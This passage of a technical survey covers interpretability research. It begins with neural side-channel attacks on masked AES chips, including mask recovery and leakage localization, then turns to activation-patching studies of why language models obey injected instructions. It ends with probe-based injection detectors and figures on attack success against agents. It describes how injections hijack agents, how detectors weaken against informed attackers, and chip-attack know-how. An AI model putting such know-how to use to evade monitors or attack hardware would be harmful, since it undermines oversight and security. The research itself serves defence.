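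An analyst can therefore write down plausible computations before looking inside an attack network, but nobody can write a comparable equation for whether a language model will follow a sentence in an email. Attack networks are also far smaller than language models, often with fewer than a million weights.

The inputs to these networks are harder to edit than a language model's. A researcher can change one word of a prompt and leave the rest alone, but cannot change the mask in a recorded trace and often doesn't know what the mask was.

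In *It's Not Just a Phase*, Karayalçin, Krček and Picek (2025) analysed attack networks without using the masks. Karayalçin and colleagues later published the work at NeurIPS under a new title. The February 2025 version covers three public sets of recordings, all from chips running masked AES-128.

| Data set | Processor | Signal | Training traces | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHES CTF 2018 | 32-bit ARM | power | 30,000 | 4 layers of 40 neurons |
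| ESHARD | 32-bit ARM | electromagnetic | 90,000 | 4 layers of 40 neurons |
| ASCAD | 8-bit AVR | electromagnetic | 200,000 | 6 layers of 100 neurons |

All the networks were plain multilayer perceptrons. The researchers analysed each one on 10,000 further traces, and only after it had recovered the correct key byte.

### Finding the moment when a network learns

Networks trained on masked chips often make no progress for a while and then improve suddenly. Karayalçin and colleagues located these jumps with a measure called perceived information:

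PI = H(Y) + average of log₂ p(y | trace)

H(Y), the uncertainty about the secret before anyone sees the trace, is 8 bits for a random byte. The second term uses the probability p that the network gives to the correct value y. A network that gives every value a probability of 1/256 scores 8 − 8 = 0. One that always gives the correct value a probability of 1/64 scores 8 − 6 = 2 bits. A network that gives high probabilities to wrong values can score below zero, for instance after memorising its training traces.

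Perceived information is a lower bound on the information the trace contains. A score of zero may therefore mean that the network missed a leak, just as a failed correlation analysis may result from a poor leakage model.

On the CHES CTF traces, perceived information rose between epochs 15 and 40 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), levelled off, and rose again between epochs 70 and 85. The researchers examined the network after each rise to see what had changed.

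### Hamming weights inside the network

The researchers first examined the logits, the network's raw scores for each possible output. Single predictions were often barely better than guesses, so the researchers averaged the logits over all traces with the same correct answer. For the CHES CTF dataset, the network predicted the Hamming weight of the S-box output, from 0 to 8. Its logits separated high weights from low ones at epoch 50, and also separated even weights from odd ones at epoch 100.

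Both patterns follow from masking if the network can read only the Hamming weight of each share. For two shares a and b of a secret:

HW(a ⊕ b) = HW(a) + HW(b) − 2 × HW(a AND b)

The last term is always even, so the secret's weight is odd exactly when the sum of the two shares' weights is odd. The formula also gives the secret's average weight for random shares of given weights:

| | HW(b) = 0 | HW(b) = 2 | HW(b) = 4 | HW(b) = 6 | HW(b) = 8 |
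|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HW(a) = 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| HW(a) = 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| HW(a) = 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| HW(a) = 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| HW(a) = 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

When the weights of a secret's two shares are plotted against each other, low-weight secrets lie along one diagonal and high-weight secrets along the other. Karayalçin and colleagues found the same layout inside the network when they plotted each trace by two principal components of the first layer's activations, which are the directions in which the activations vary most. By epoch 100 the plot had become a grid of alternating even and odd points, with about nine steps for the nine possible weights. This suggests that each component represents the weight of one share.

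A rough estimate of the two weights is enough to tell high from low, but an error of 1 in either weight turns even into odd. That may be why the network learned the even-odd distinction later. The ESHARD network improved only once, around epoch 4, and never learned the even-odd distinction.

### Recovering the masks by patching

The grid shows only a correlation between activations and secrets. To test whether the network used the two components as the hypothesis predicts, Karayalçin and colleagues fixed one near a corner of the grid and let the other vary. They chose the constant by hand, whereas activation patching usually takes a value from a donor run. If the fixed component represents a share of weight 0, the secret equals the other share, and the network should output that share's weight. Perin and colleagues had used a similar patch in *I Know What Your Layers Did* (2022), but they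 needed to know the masks.

The patched network's outputs clustered around the common weights of 3 to 5, so the researchers ranked the traces by how much higher its logits were for high weights than for low ones. A random byte has weight 0 with probability 1/256 and weight 1 with probability 8/256, so with 10,000 traces they could assign weight 0 to the lowest 39 or so, weight 1 to the next 313, and so on. They obtained the weights of the other share by letting the other component vary instead.

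They then looked for the recovered weights in the original traces, using the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). At each moment, the SNR is the variation in the average reading as a value changes, divided by the variation in readings when the value stays the same. The SNR for one share's weights spiked where the chip loaded and prepared the mask, and the SNR for the other's spiked later, where the chip handled the masked S-box output. This matches the program's order of operations, so it is better evidence than the grid alone. For ESHARD, the researchers also found that the distributions of the recovered and real weights matched closely, although they judged this from plots.

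Here the method recovers the mask's Hamming weight, which contains only about 2.5 of the mask's 8 bits of information. An evaluator can still use it to identify which operations the network exploits. It could also help an attacker, because chips often use the same mask for several bytes. Someone who breaks one byte with great effort could use the recovered information to attack the others as if they had much weaker protection.

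### A harder data set

On ASCAD, the leak comes mainly from the lowest bits of each byte. The network had to predict the S-box output, which can take 256 values. Karayalçin and colleagues trained a probe for each bit of the S-box's input and output. Perceived information became positive between epochs 8 and 12, as the probes for the two lowest input bits improved. It then rose slightly until epoch 25, as the probes for the two lowest output bits improved. Accuracy for the other bits stayed around 55%, close to chance.

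The researchers tested how much of the network's behaviour these four bits explain by training a probe on the last layer to predict their 16 combinations. They then divided the predicted probability of each combination evenly among the byte values that fit it. The resulting predictions had a perceived information of 2.47 bits, compared with 2.58 for the network itself, so the four bits account for nearly all the information the network extracted.

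Recovering the masks was less successful. The researchers first patched the components they had found in the second layer, but this did not work, so they looked for a similar structure in the first layer and patched there. This changed the outputs, and the recovered values left traces at the expected moments, but these were much weaker than those of the real shares. Some shares split into only two or three groups instead of four, and the recovered input shares did not combine to give the correct secret. The experiment supports a causal role for the components but did not recover usable masks.

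In *Mechanistic Interpretability in Deep Learning-Based Side-Channel Attacks*, a Leiden bachelor thesis that Karayalçin co-supervised, Sips (2025) tried the techniques on a smaller perceptron, with three layers of 20 neurons, and on a convolutional network. A convolutional network slides small filters along the trace, so it tolerates shifts in timing. Sips also used ASCAD, but with 1,400 readings from a short window around the leak instead of 2,000 condensed from a window of 20,000.

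| Technique | Convolutional network | Small perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived information | rose over the first 30 epochs, then more slowly | rose over the first 20 epochs, then flattened |
| Probes for the two lowest input bits | about 60% accurate | about 60% accurate |
| Logits | peaks mostly matched the expected values | clear for only some groups of traces |
| Principal components | two or three visible groups for the input bits | some grouping, with much noise |

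The same two input bits stood out in both of these networks and in the original one, which suggests that the chip leaks them and that they are not a quirk of one network. This is weak evidence about other chips, because all three networks learned from the same recordings. Sips did not report any patching, the one step that tests causation, but recommended it for future work.

Attack networks are also becoming more complex. Hajra and Mukhopadhyay have designed a transformer for long traces, and their *Black Box to Blueprint* (2025) visualises how leakage propagates through such networks.

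### Why attribution can miss a leak

A chip designer may care more about when the chip leaks than about what the network computes. Many researchers have tried to find those moments with attribution methods, which estimate how much each reading in a trace influences the network's prediction. Occlusion methods replace a reading with a neutral value. Other methods calculate how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the reading.

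Gammell, Raghunathan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables*, explain why these methods can overlook leaks. Suppose that a trace contains two noise-free readings. They could both show the secret bit, or each could show one share of it:

| | Two copies of the secret bit | Two shares of the secret bit |
|---|---|---|
| Information from one reading alone | 1 bit | 0 bits |
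| Information it adds if the other is known | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Simple statistics such as correlation test each moment separately, so they miss a secret that is split into shares and revealed only by combining them. Occluding one reading at a time detects the shares, but it misses readings that carry the same information, because the network can still use the other copy. Redundancy also kept single faults from revealing the parts of the triplicated control circuit in OpenTitan's AES block. A masked chip typically handles several pairs of shares that reveal the same secret, so each pair can look unimportant while the others remain.

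Occluding several readings at once helps only if the chosen group contains all the copies. The number of runs needed to test every pair of windows grows with the square of the trace's length.

A network may also never learn to use a leak. *Power side-channel leakage localization through adversarial training of deep neural networks* (Gammell, Raghunathan and Roy, 2024) cites evidence that networks can ignore XOR relationships when simpler ones are available. Attribution may then describe the network correctly but miss some of the chip's leaks.

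### An opponent that hides readings

The 2025 method, Adversarial Leakage Localization, trains a network to predict the secret while an opponent erases readings at random to make the task harder. The opponent chooses a probability γ_t of erasing the reading at each moment t, subject to a fixed budget C:

Σ_t γ_t / (1 − γ_t) = C

Erasing a reading half the time counts as 1 unit toward the opponent's limit, and erasing it 90% of the time counts as 9. The opponent therefore cannot erase everything and has to focus on the readings whose loss worsens the predictions most. After training, γ_t is the leakage score for moment t.

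With the two copies above and a budget of 2, the opponent does best to divide the budget equally, so both copies get a score of 0.5. Each copy is then erased half the time, and both disappear in a quarter of cases. If the opponent used the whole budget on one copy, it would erase that copy two thirds of the time, but the other would always remain and fully expose the secret. An equal split is also best for two shares, since it leaves the complete pair visible in a quarter of cases, compared with a third if the opponent uses the whole budget on one share.

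Gammell and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with one irrelevant reading and a growing number of noisy pairs of shares. It still ranked the shares above the irrelevant reading with up to 64 times as many pairs as the best earlier neural method could handle.

In simulated AES traces, where the researchers knew when the secret was in use, the scores peaked at the right instructions. But nearby moments also scored highly when the simulation smoothed the power signal, as real measuring equipment does. With smoothing, even a reading taken just before the chip handles the secret can help, because the network can use it to subtract some of the noise from the next reading. A high score therefore means that a reading is useful to an attacker, not necessarily that the chip was handling the secret at that moment.

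### Scoring without the full truth

Nobody has a complete list of the moments when a real chip leaks information. The 2024 version of the method worked on synthetic data but gave weak results on real traces, partly because the researchers had no such list to guide their choice of settings. For the 2025 version, they scored each ranking of moments with four imperfect measures.

| Score | Calculation | Main weakness |
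|---|---|---|
| Agreement with known leaks | rank correlation with the SNR of internal values known to leak | ignores leaks that nobody has identified |
| Small attack | traces needed to find the key using the 20 highest-ranked readings | ignores all other readings |
| Revealing from the top | average performance of an attack network as readings appear, highest-ranked first | depends on which leaks that network uses |
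| Revealing from the bottom | the same, lowest-ranked first; a good ranking keeps performance poor for longer | depends on which leaks that network uses |

The researchers adjusted the small attack for masked chips by dividing the trace into ten segments and taking the two highest-ranked readings from each, because the 20 highest-ranked readings overall might all show the same share.

The next table shows agreement with known leaks on six data sets. A perfect match scores 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.

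| Data set | SNR | Correlation | Occluding one reading | Occluding pairs of windows | Adversarial method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCAD, fixed key (masked) | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| ASCAD, variable key (masked) | −0.09 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| DPAv4 (AES, masks known) | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| AES-HD (AES, unmasked) | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| OTiAiT (elliptic curves) | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
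| OTP (RSA) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

On the bottom four data sets, where single readings reveal the secret, the better of the two simple statistics beat every neural method. Part of this advantage comes from the test itself, because the "known leaks" there are the SNR of the secret, calculated from other traces. For AES-HD, the agreement between the SNR values from the two sets of traces was only 0.19, so the reference ranking is mostly noise and small differences on that data set mean little. Still, Gammell and colleagues concede that their experiments give no compelling reason to prefer neural methods for leaks of this kind. The statistics also take much less computation and have no settings to tune.

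The adversarial method had a clear lead on the masked data, and the small attack confirmed it. The attack using the readings selected by the adversarial method needed 459 traces for the fixed-key version of ASCAD and 394 for the variable-key version, compared with 642 and 710 for the best attribution method on each. Revealing readings in order, starting with the highest-ranked, gave mixed results.

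Correlation with the unmasked secret scores 0.52 on fixed-key ASCAD, equal to the best attribution score, even though it should find nothing there. Gammell and colleagues suspect that the statistic happens to rule out moments far from the chip's clock ticks. Its advantage disappeared under the other scores. A moderate agreement score can thus reflect the general shape of a trace without any information about the secret.

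The list of known leaks has also changed. When Benadjila and colleagues released ASCAD, they attributed its leakage to two pairs of internal values. Egger and colleagues found more leaking values in 2022, and Gammell and colleagues used eight in total for their reference ranking. Before 2022, a method that correctly found the extra leaks would have scored lower for it. On the variable-key traces, the adversarial method found all three main pairs of shares, while the strongest attribution method clearly showed only one.

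## Activation patching on compliance with injected instructions

Researchers can use activation patching to study why a language model follows a planted instruction, by copying activations from runs in which the model refused into runs in which it complied. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for the technique, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

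### Replacing one activation

*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates activation patching with two prompts and three runs. In the first two runs, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the researcher gives the model the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the activation at one layer and one token position with the activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce that answer in this context. Researchers usually repeat the test over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

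In symbols, let h_i(B) be the vector at position i after a given layer in the original run, and h_i(S) the vector at the same place in the donor run. For a chosen set of positions M, the patched state is:

h_i = h_i(S) if i is in M, and h_i(B) otherwise

The model computes all later layers from this mixture. After an early patch, attention in the later layers can still bring back the original information from positions outside M. After a patch on the last token at the last layer, the next word depends only on the donor, because the model predicts it from that vector alone. A sweep that patches only the last token will therefore tend to show larger effects at later layers in any model. The informative results are where the rise begins and whether one donor has a larger effect than another.

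### A sweep through the layers

Wen and colleagues gave their five models, of 4 to 32 billion parameters, the role of a customer-service agent for an invented company. In the system prompt, they instructed each model to answer only questions about that company. The 300 test queries included direct attacks, attacks disguised as plausible stories, and harmless questions. They used keywords to label answers as compliant or resistant and checked the labels with a second language model.

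Qwen3-4B complied in 28% of cases, which left about 84 runs to patch. For each layer, the researchers averaged the state of the last prompt token over the runs in which the model resisted. They then replaced the last prompt token's state in each compliant run with this average and let the model continue. The flip rate is the share of these patched runs in which the model refused.

A probe could detect an attack with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, but patching had little effect through layer 18. The flip rate rose sharply from layer 19 and peaked at 91.7% at layer 24. In the other models, the flip rate peaked between 63% and 91% of the way through the network.

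Layer 24 is less distinctive than a single peak suggests. In a second set of measurements, patching layer 24 flipped 90.5% of the 84 runs and patching layer 28 flipped 89.3%, a difference of one run. Wen and colleagues consider the range of effective layers more reliable than the exact peak, which shifts by several layers between prompt templates.

### Donors and controls

To check whether any large disturbance would have the same effect, Wen and colleagues repeated the patch at layer 24 with three other donors: the average state for harmless questions, the average for compliant runs, and a random state. They made the random state by moving from the compliant average in a random direction, by the distance between the compliant and resistant averages. All three had substantially smaller effects than the resistant average.

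A further test used prompts that sometimes led to compliance and sometimes to refusal when the researchers sampled several answers.

| Donor at layer 24 | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Resistant average | 0.93 |
| Resistant donor with matched content | 0.87 |
| Compliant average | 0.54 |
| Random, same distance | 0.15 |

The random donor lowered the refusal rate, so disturbance alone does not explain the rise to 0.93. The matched donor had almost the same effect as the average, so differences in subject matter probably do not explain it either.

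The test also bears on the idea that the model decides at layer 24. Sampling begins only after the model has processed the prompt, so for a given prompt the last token's state is the same whether the model goes on to comply or refuse. Sampling then determines which it does, with odds set by that state. This fits with *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), which found that a measure of how far the model mistakes the source of a text predicts, before the first output token, whether an attack will succeed.

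An average activation used as a patch can be unlike any the network normally produces, just as the average of points spread around a circle is the centre, where none of the points lies. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions, including patches along an average difference, produce states outside a network's normal range. In constructed examples, such states activated pathways that the network did not normally use and still produced the behaviour the researcher expected. Grant and colleagues do not conclude that studies using these interventions are wrong, because some departures from the normal range do not affect later layers.

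One result from Wen and colleagues may reflect this problem. At layers 28 to 32, the compliant average also began to cause refusals, which it should not do if it carried only information about complying. Part of the resistant donor's effect at those layers may therefore come from replacing a particular state with any average. The difference between donors distinguishes layer 24 more clearly than its flip rate does.

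### Eight directions out of 2,560

Replacing the whole state transfers everything the donor contains, so Wen and colleagues tested how little of it they could change. They found the directions in which the compliant and resistant states varied most and moved the compliant state toward the resistant average only along the first k of these:

h → h + P_k(μ − h)

Here μ is the resistant average, and P_k keeps only the part of the difference along the k directions. The table gives the flip rates at each model's peak layer.

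| Directions changed | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 54.3% | 45.6% |
| 8 | 81.0% | 80.2% | 72.5% |
| 64 | 90.5% | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| All | 90.5% | 87.7% | 81.3% |

Eight directions gave about 90% of the full effect in each model. In a slightly different version of the test on the smallest model, the eight chosen directions flipped 85.7% of runs, while eight random directions with the same total energy flipped 38.1%. The choice of directions matters, but the random ones still flipped almost half as many runs.

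Wen and colleagues take the result as a sign of a structured circuit. But the directions don't identify the circuit's components, because any attention head or MLP in the preceding layers could have written to them.

### A leverage point and a computation site

Wen and colleagues tested whether layer 24 itself produces the signal by replacing only the output of its attention sublayer, then only the output of its MLP. They did the same at six other layers.

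| Layer | Whole state | Attention output only | MLP output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 7.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 16 | 15.5% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| 24 | 90.5% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 28 | 89.3% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| 32 | 85.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 36 | 88.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% |

A layer can have so much influence while its own parts have so little because each part only adds to the state that enters the layer. Suppose that positive numbers favour complying and negative numbers favour refusing. In a compliant run, the incoming state contributes 6, and the attention and MLP outputs contribute 1 each. In the resistant average the contributions are −6, −1 and −1. (These numbers are invented.)

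| Replaced from the resistant average | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 | complies |
| Attention output | 6 − 1 + 1 = 6 | complies |
| MLP output | 6 + 1 − 1 = 6 | complies |
| Whole state | −6 − 1 − 1 = −8 | refuses |

Replacing one part's output leaves the incoming 6 unchanged. Wen and colleagues conclude that most of the signal reaches layer 24 from earlier layers. They call layer 24 a leverage point, where an intervention can change the outcome, rather than the site where the model computes that outcome.

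This reading is sensible, but the experiment did not patch the attention and MLP outputs of layer 24 together. If each can substitute for the other, patching one at a time will understate their joint effect, just as single faults missed the triplicated logic in the AES control circuit.

### The instruction's own tokens

The late rise also depends on which token the researchers patched. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, compared two token positions in three Llama models, using ordinary instructions with one-word answers. In one task, the prompt contains a fruit, a metal and an instruction to return one of them. The donor prompt differs only in the keyword that specifies which one.

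Patching the keyword's own position at early layers usually switched the answer, but the effect fell to nearly zero after a layer called the onset. In the largest model, patching the last token had no effect before the onset. The flip rate then rose, but not as high as it had when the keyword was patched. Patching tokens that were the same in both prompts never changed the answer. The onset came at about the same depth when the task had two steps.

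Pola and Balasubramanian interpret the onset as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and starts carrying it out. A more cautious description is that later layers no longer depend on activations at the keyword's position because the relevant information has moved elsewhere. Either way, patching early layers can have a large effect or almost none, depending on the token position. The finding that early layers have little influence over compliance therefore applies to the last prompt token. Wen and colleagues did not run the same sweep on the tokens of the injected instruction, where early patches might have had a large effect.

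### Sources and relays

Activation patching can also favour components that pass a signal on over those that create it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, studied this difference by copying weights instead of activations. They took a base model and a version of the same model trained to follow instructions, and moved the weights of one attention head or one MLP neuron from the trained version into the base. The score for a component c is:

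E(c) = (F(base with c's trained weights) − F(base)) / (F(trained) − F(base))

F measures how closely an internal state matches a direction associated with following the instruction. A score of 0.2 means the component's weights alone restored a fifth of the difference between the models.

On a task that required answers in capital letters, activation patching identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified mainly neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of those heads badly damaged performance. Restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of it, and restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the neurons are plausible sources of the signal and that the heads collect it and pass it on.

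They also traced which early neurons feed into the 20 top-ranked heads. Across six tasks on the smallest model, an average of 54% of the neurons traced from the best-matching head were also on the weight-patching list. The mean over all 20 heads was 35%. The two methods therefore seem to find connected parts of one process, although many of the neurons differ.

The study covers harmless formatting instructions, and only the six tasks for which the researchers found a reliable direction. It also explains a difference between two models, so it would assign no importance to a component that mattered equally in both. But it supports the caution about layer 24, since replacing a component's activation can have a critical effect on a behaviour even if training stored that behaviour elsewhere.

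### Selecting attention heads

A defence may need to act on only some of a layer's components. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, looked for the attention heads that give a user's instruction too much weight when it conflicts with the system prompt, for example over which language to answer in. For each head, they calculated how much each instruction's tokens contribute directly to the score of the predicted next word, and they selected heads in which the user's instruction contributes more. In those heads, they multiplied the information from the system instruction by 3.5 and that from the user's instruction by 0.25.

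The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the system prompt in each of four versions of the test, and how often its output degenerated into repetition.

| Heads edited | Obeyed system prompt | Repetitive output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6–10.8% | not reported |
| Selected heads | 79.2–85.6% | 0.02% |
| All heads | 80.6–86.3% | 0.29% |
| A random half | 58.6–69.2% | 0.35% |
| All except the selected heads | 5.4–16.2% | 0.38% |
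| Heads selected by a gradient method | 78.9–86.2% | 0.02% |

Editing the selected heads has a high success rate, but editing every head works just as well, so the first two rows of Zeng and colleagues' results are not enough to show that the selected heads are the mechanism. Editing all the other heads achieves almost nothing, which is much better evidence that the selection matters. Editing a random half of the heads presumably succeeds as often as it does because that half includes many of the selected ones.

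The selection is coarser than it appears in the table. In these models, several heads share the same stored information, and Zeng and colleagues edit it for the whole group if any one head qualifies. They do not establish whether the heads form a stable circuit with a causal role in prioritizing one instruction over another.

### Changing two components at once

A flip rate describes one replacement in an otherwise unchanged run. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether a component's measured effect would stay the same if another component upstream changed as well. Patching one place at a time generally cannot answer this. Their test needs four measurements of the output Y:

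T = Y(both changed) − Y(only A changed) − Y(only B changed) + Y(neither changed)

In the second and third terms, the researcher holds the other component at its original output, whereas in ordinary patching a downstream component recomputes its output. If the two effects are additive, T is zero. In the earlier invented example, where the system fails only if both copies of a part are missing, T is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so it detects the dependence that single removals missed.

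Kadu and colleagues applied the test to a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that completes a sentence about two people with the right name. They changed an upstream head and checked whether the effect of a downstream head, which copies the name to the output, stayed the same. In the median run, the effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size, though the largest change at a single tested state was typically 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small change.

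The result is reassuring but narrow. The researchers fixed the downstream head's output, so they did not test whether the upstream head changes it. They class the result as exploratory because the comparison with control heads was inconclusive. For prompt injection, the flip rates at layer 24 do not measure how that layer's influence would change if a defence also altered an earlier head.

### Other kinds of attack

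Wen and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on attacks other than their own direct ones, and the results were very uneven. These attacks came from Gandalf, a public collection written by people; BIPIA, a Microsoft benchmark; and a varied set that combines two other public collections. The researchers presented BIPIA's attack texts as user messages, without the documents meant to contain them.

| Attacks | Compliant runs | Layer | Resistant donor | Random donor |
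|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised direct attacks | not reported | 30 | 96.5% | 0% |
| BIPIA | 23 | 24 | 69.6% | 13.0% |
| BIPIA | 23 | 36 | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Gandalf | 44 | 24 | 65.9% | 31.8% |
| Gandalf | 44 | 28 | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| Varied public attacks | 90 | 24 | 12.2% | 1.1% |
| Indirect injection | 150 | 36 | 43.3% | 43.3% |

The random donor flipped between 0% and 61% of runs, so a flip rate means little without a control at the same layer on the same attacks. At layer 36 on BIPIA, a random state matched the 60.9% flip rate. On the disguised attacks, the average state for harmless questions flipped 42.1% of runs, so even there the resistant donor's advantage depends on which control it is compared with.

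On the varied public attacks, the patch flipped at most 11 of 90 runs, even though its donor came from the same collections. A donor from the original customer-service attacks did somewhat better, flipping 18.9%. Wen and colleagues emphasise that the peak was again at layer 24, but each of the later layers they tested still flipped 9 runs. The contrast with the first 18 layers, where no more than 3 runs flipped, is better supported than the exact location of the peak.

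Indirect injection matters most for agents. Wen and colleagues built 600 prompts, covering 300 topics, in which the attack sat inside retrieved text. The peak effect of the resistant average from these prompts was no better than that of the random donor. On a separate pilot set, a donor from the direct attacks flipped 95.5% of 44 compliant runs at layer 24, while the pilot set's own donor flipped 15.9%.

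They attribute this to differences between topics, which they say obscured the contrast between complying and refusing in the first donor. This is plausible, but they report results for the cleaner donor only on the pilot set, which framed the attacks differently and had a compliance rate of 73% instead of 25%. The published comparison on that set also lacks a random donor. And a state taken from clear refusals may produce a refusal in almost any run, so the 95.5% shows that layer 24 can redirect the output, but not that indirect attacks take effect there.

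### Agents, reasoning and mixtures of experts

The effect disappeared in tests with agents. Wen and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on two benchmarks that measure whether poisoned tool outputs can make an agent do something harmful. The model took the attacker's action in 36 of 62 cases on one and 10 of 24 on the other. They patched the last prompt token and, separately, the token at which the agent commits to the action. Neither patch outperformed one from a random donor at any layer. They suggest that an agent reaches its decision over several generated tokens, so no single position controls it.

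Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found large effects from single-position edits on one of the same benchmarks, AgentDojo. They averaged the internal states of runs in which an attack had hijacked the agent, subtracted the average for runs that had resisted, and used the difference as a direction d. Their edit reduces the state's component along d when it exceeds the normal level μ:

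h → h − λ × max(0, h·d − μ) × d

The constant λ sets the strength. The table shows the attack's success rate in 96 runs of Qwen-2.5-7B with the edit at layer 20.

| Position edited | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Last token before the action | 31.3% |
| Injected text | 28.1% |
| Random token | 83.3% |

The two studies differ in the model, the type of edit and the number of hijacked runs, and no published experiment shows which of these explains their different results. Yu and colleagues' findings also support part of Wen and colleagues' account. In runs with three or more steps, editing one position at layer 24 left attack success at 84.1%, compared with 38.6% at layer 20. Over all 96 runs, editing at both layers 20 and 22 reduced attack success to 27.1%. A direction learned from one source of attacks, such as Slack messages, worked poorly on others, such as poisoned memory.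 Yu and colleagues say they have located sensitive states, not a complete circuit.

Another experiment by Yu and colleagues shows how hard it is to identify what a patch transfers. They computed a direction that separates instructions from data, then swapped only the component along that direction between a request for the weather and a request for a calculation. At layer 20, this switched the chosen tool in 96% of cases, compared with 6% when they swapped everything else. Both prompts were genuine user instructions, so if the direction encoded only the difference between instructions and data, its value would have been nearly the same in both and the swap should have done nothing. The direction must therefore also carry information about the tool, or something related to it. For this reason, Yu and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of sensitivity along the direction, not of a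 difference in role.

Wen and colleagues got weak results in two other settings. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the peak flip rate fell to 21%. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, the peak was 6%, barely above the 4% from a random donor.

### A detector at the same layer

Wen and colleagues predicted from their map that if layer 24 holds the information that governs compliance, it should also be the best layer for detecting an attack. They trained a simple classifier on the states at each layer and tested it against 100 harmless queries with vocabulary typical of attacks. The AUROC was 0.993 at layer 24, compared with 0.888 at layer 1 and 0.892 at layer 36. A separate classifier that uses only the text scored 0.709. The layer-24 detector becomes much less reliable against an attacker who knows about it, and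 the researchers do not propose it as a defence on its own.

They regard the match between the two results as outside support for the patching experiment, but this support is weaker than it appears because detection does not track the flip rate across the three layers. Attacks are detected about equally well at layers 1 and 36, although patching flips 3.6% of runs at layer 1 and 88.1% at layer 36. The classifier was also trained to separate attacks from harmless queries, not successful attacks from failed ones, so it could score highly without using any information about whether the model will comply.

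## Probes that detect injected instructions, and what they measure

A company that runs an AI agent wants to catch an attack before the agent acts on it, even if nobody knows which layer controls compliance. A probe, such as the layer-24 detector, suits this purpose because it turns activations the model already computes into a single score. Establishing what the score measures is harder, because a probe can learn any difference between its two groups of training examples, much as a fixed-against-random chip test responds to any difference between two groups of traces.

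### Training a linear probe

A linear probe takes the hidden state h, which is the model's vector at one layer and one token position. It multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

z = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that an injection is present. For example, suppose a model's hidden state has two numbers per token, w is (2, −1) and b is −1. The hidden state (1.5, 0.5) then gives z = 1.5 and p = 0.82, while (0.2, 0.4) gives z = −1 and p = 0.27.

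To train the probe, researchers label each example y = 1 if it contains an injection and y = 0 if it doesn't. They then adjust w and b to reduce the average of this loss, leaving the language model unchanged:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For an example that contains an injection, the loss is 0.20 if p is 0.82 and 1.31 if p is 0.27.

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They used AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated agent tasks from the patching studies, and read the hidden state just before each of the agent's replies. They labeled an example positive if the latest tool output contained an injection, whether or not the agent then obeyed it, and they call this condition exposure.

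The researchers trained the probes on eight combinations of application, attack type and system prompt, then tested them on 16 combinations in which all three were new. The best layer in each model reached an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979, while random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59. The best-layer scores are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the layer using the same test. The best layer was the 2nd of 32 in one model and the 38th of 78 in another, so there is no standard depth to probe.

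### A cheap first filter

Agents read large amounts of tool output, nearly all of it harmless. Having a second language model read the conversation is a careful check, but it takes about a second per output, or 278 hours for a million. A probe computes only one weighted sum per output, so developers can use it to screen everything and send only the suspicious outputs to the second model. A false alarm then triggers one more check but doesn't block anything. Kale and Vishwanath cite reports that putting probes for other risks in front of larger classifiers cut costs more than tenfold.

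Anthropic confirms in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it uses probes "across many of our products". The probes check tool results before the model acts and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. In the card's coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The probes reduced its success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18% when the model reasoned before answering. Against the older Opus 4.8 without reasoning, the rate fell from 17.44% to 4.11%. The probes made almost no difference for Mythos 5, where the rate went from 0.45% to 0.41%.

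These safeguards were switched on in the browser test mentioned in the opening section, where Opus 5 withstood the attacks in all 129 scenarios. They combined the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Without the safeguards, at least one attack succeeded in 11 scenarios with reasoning and in 15 without reasoning.

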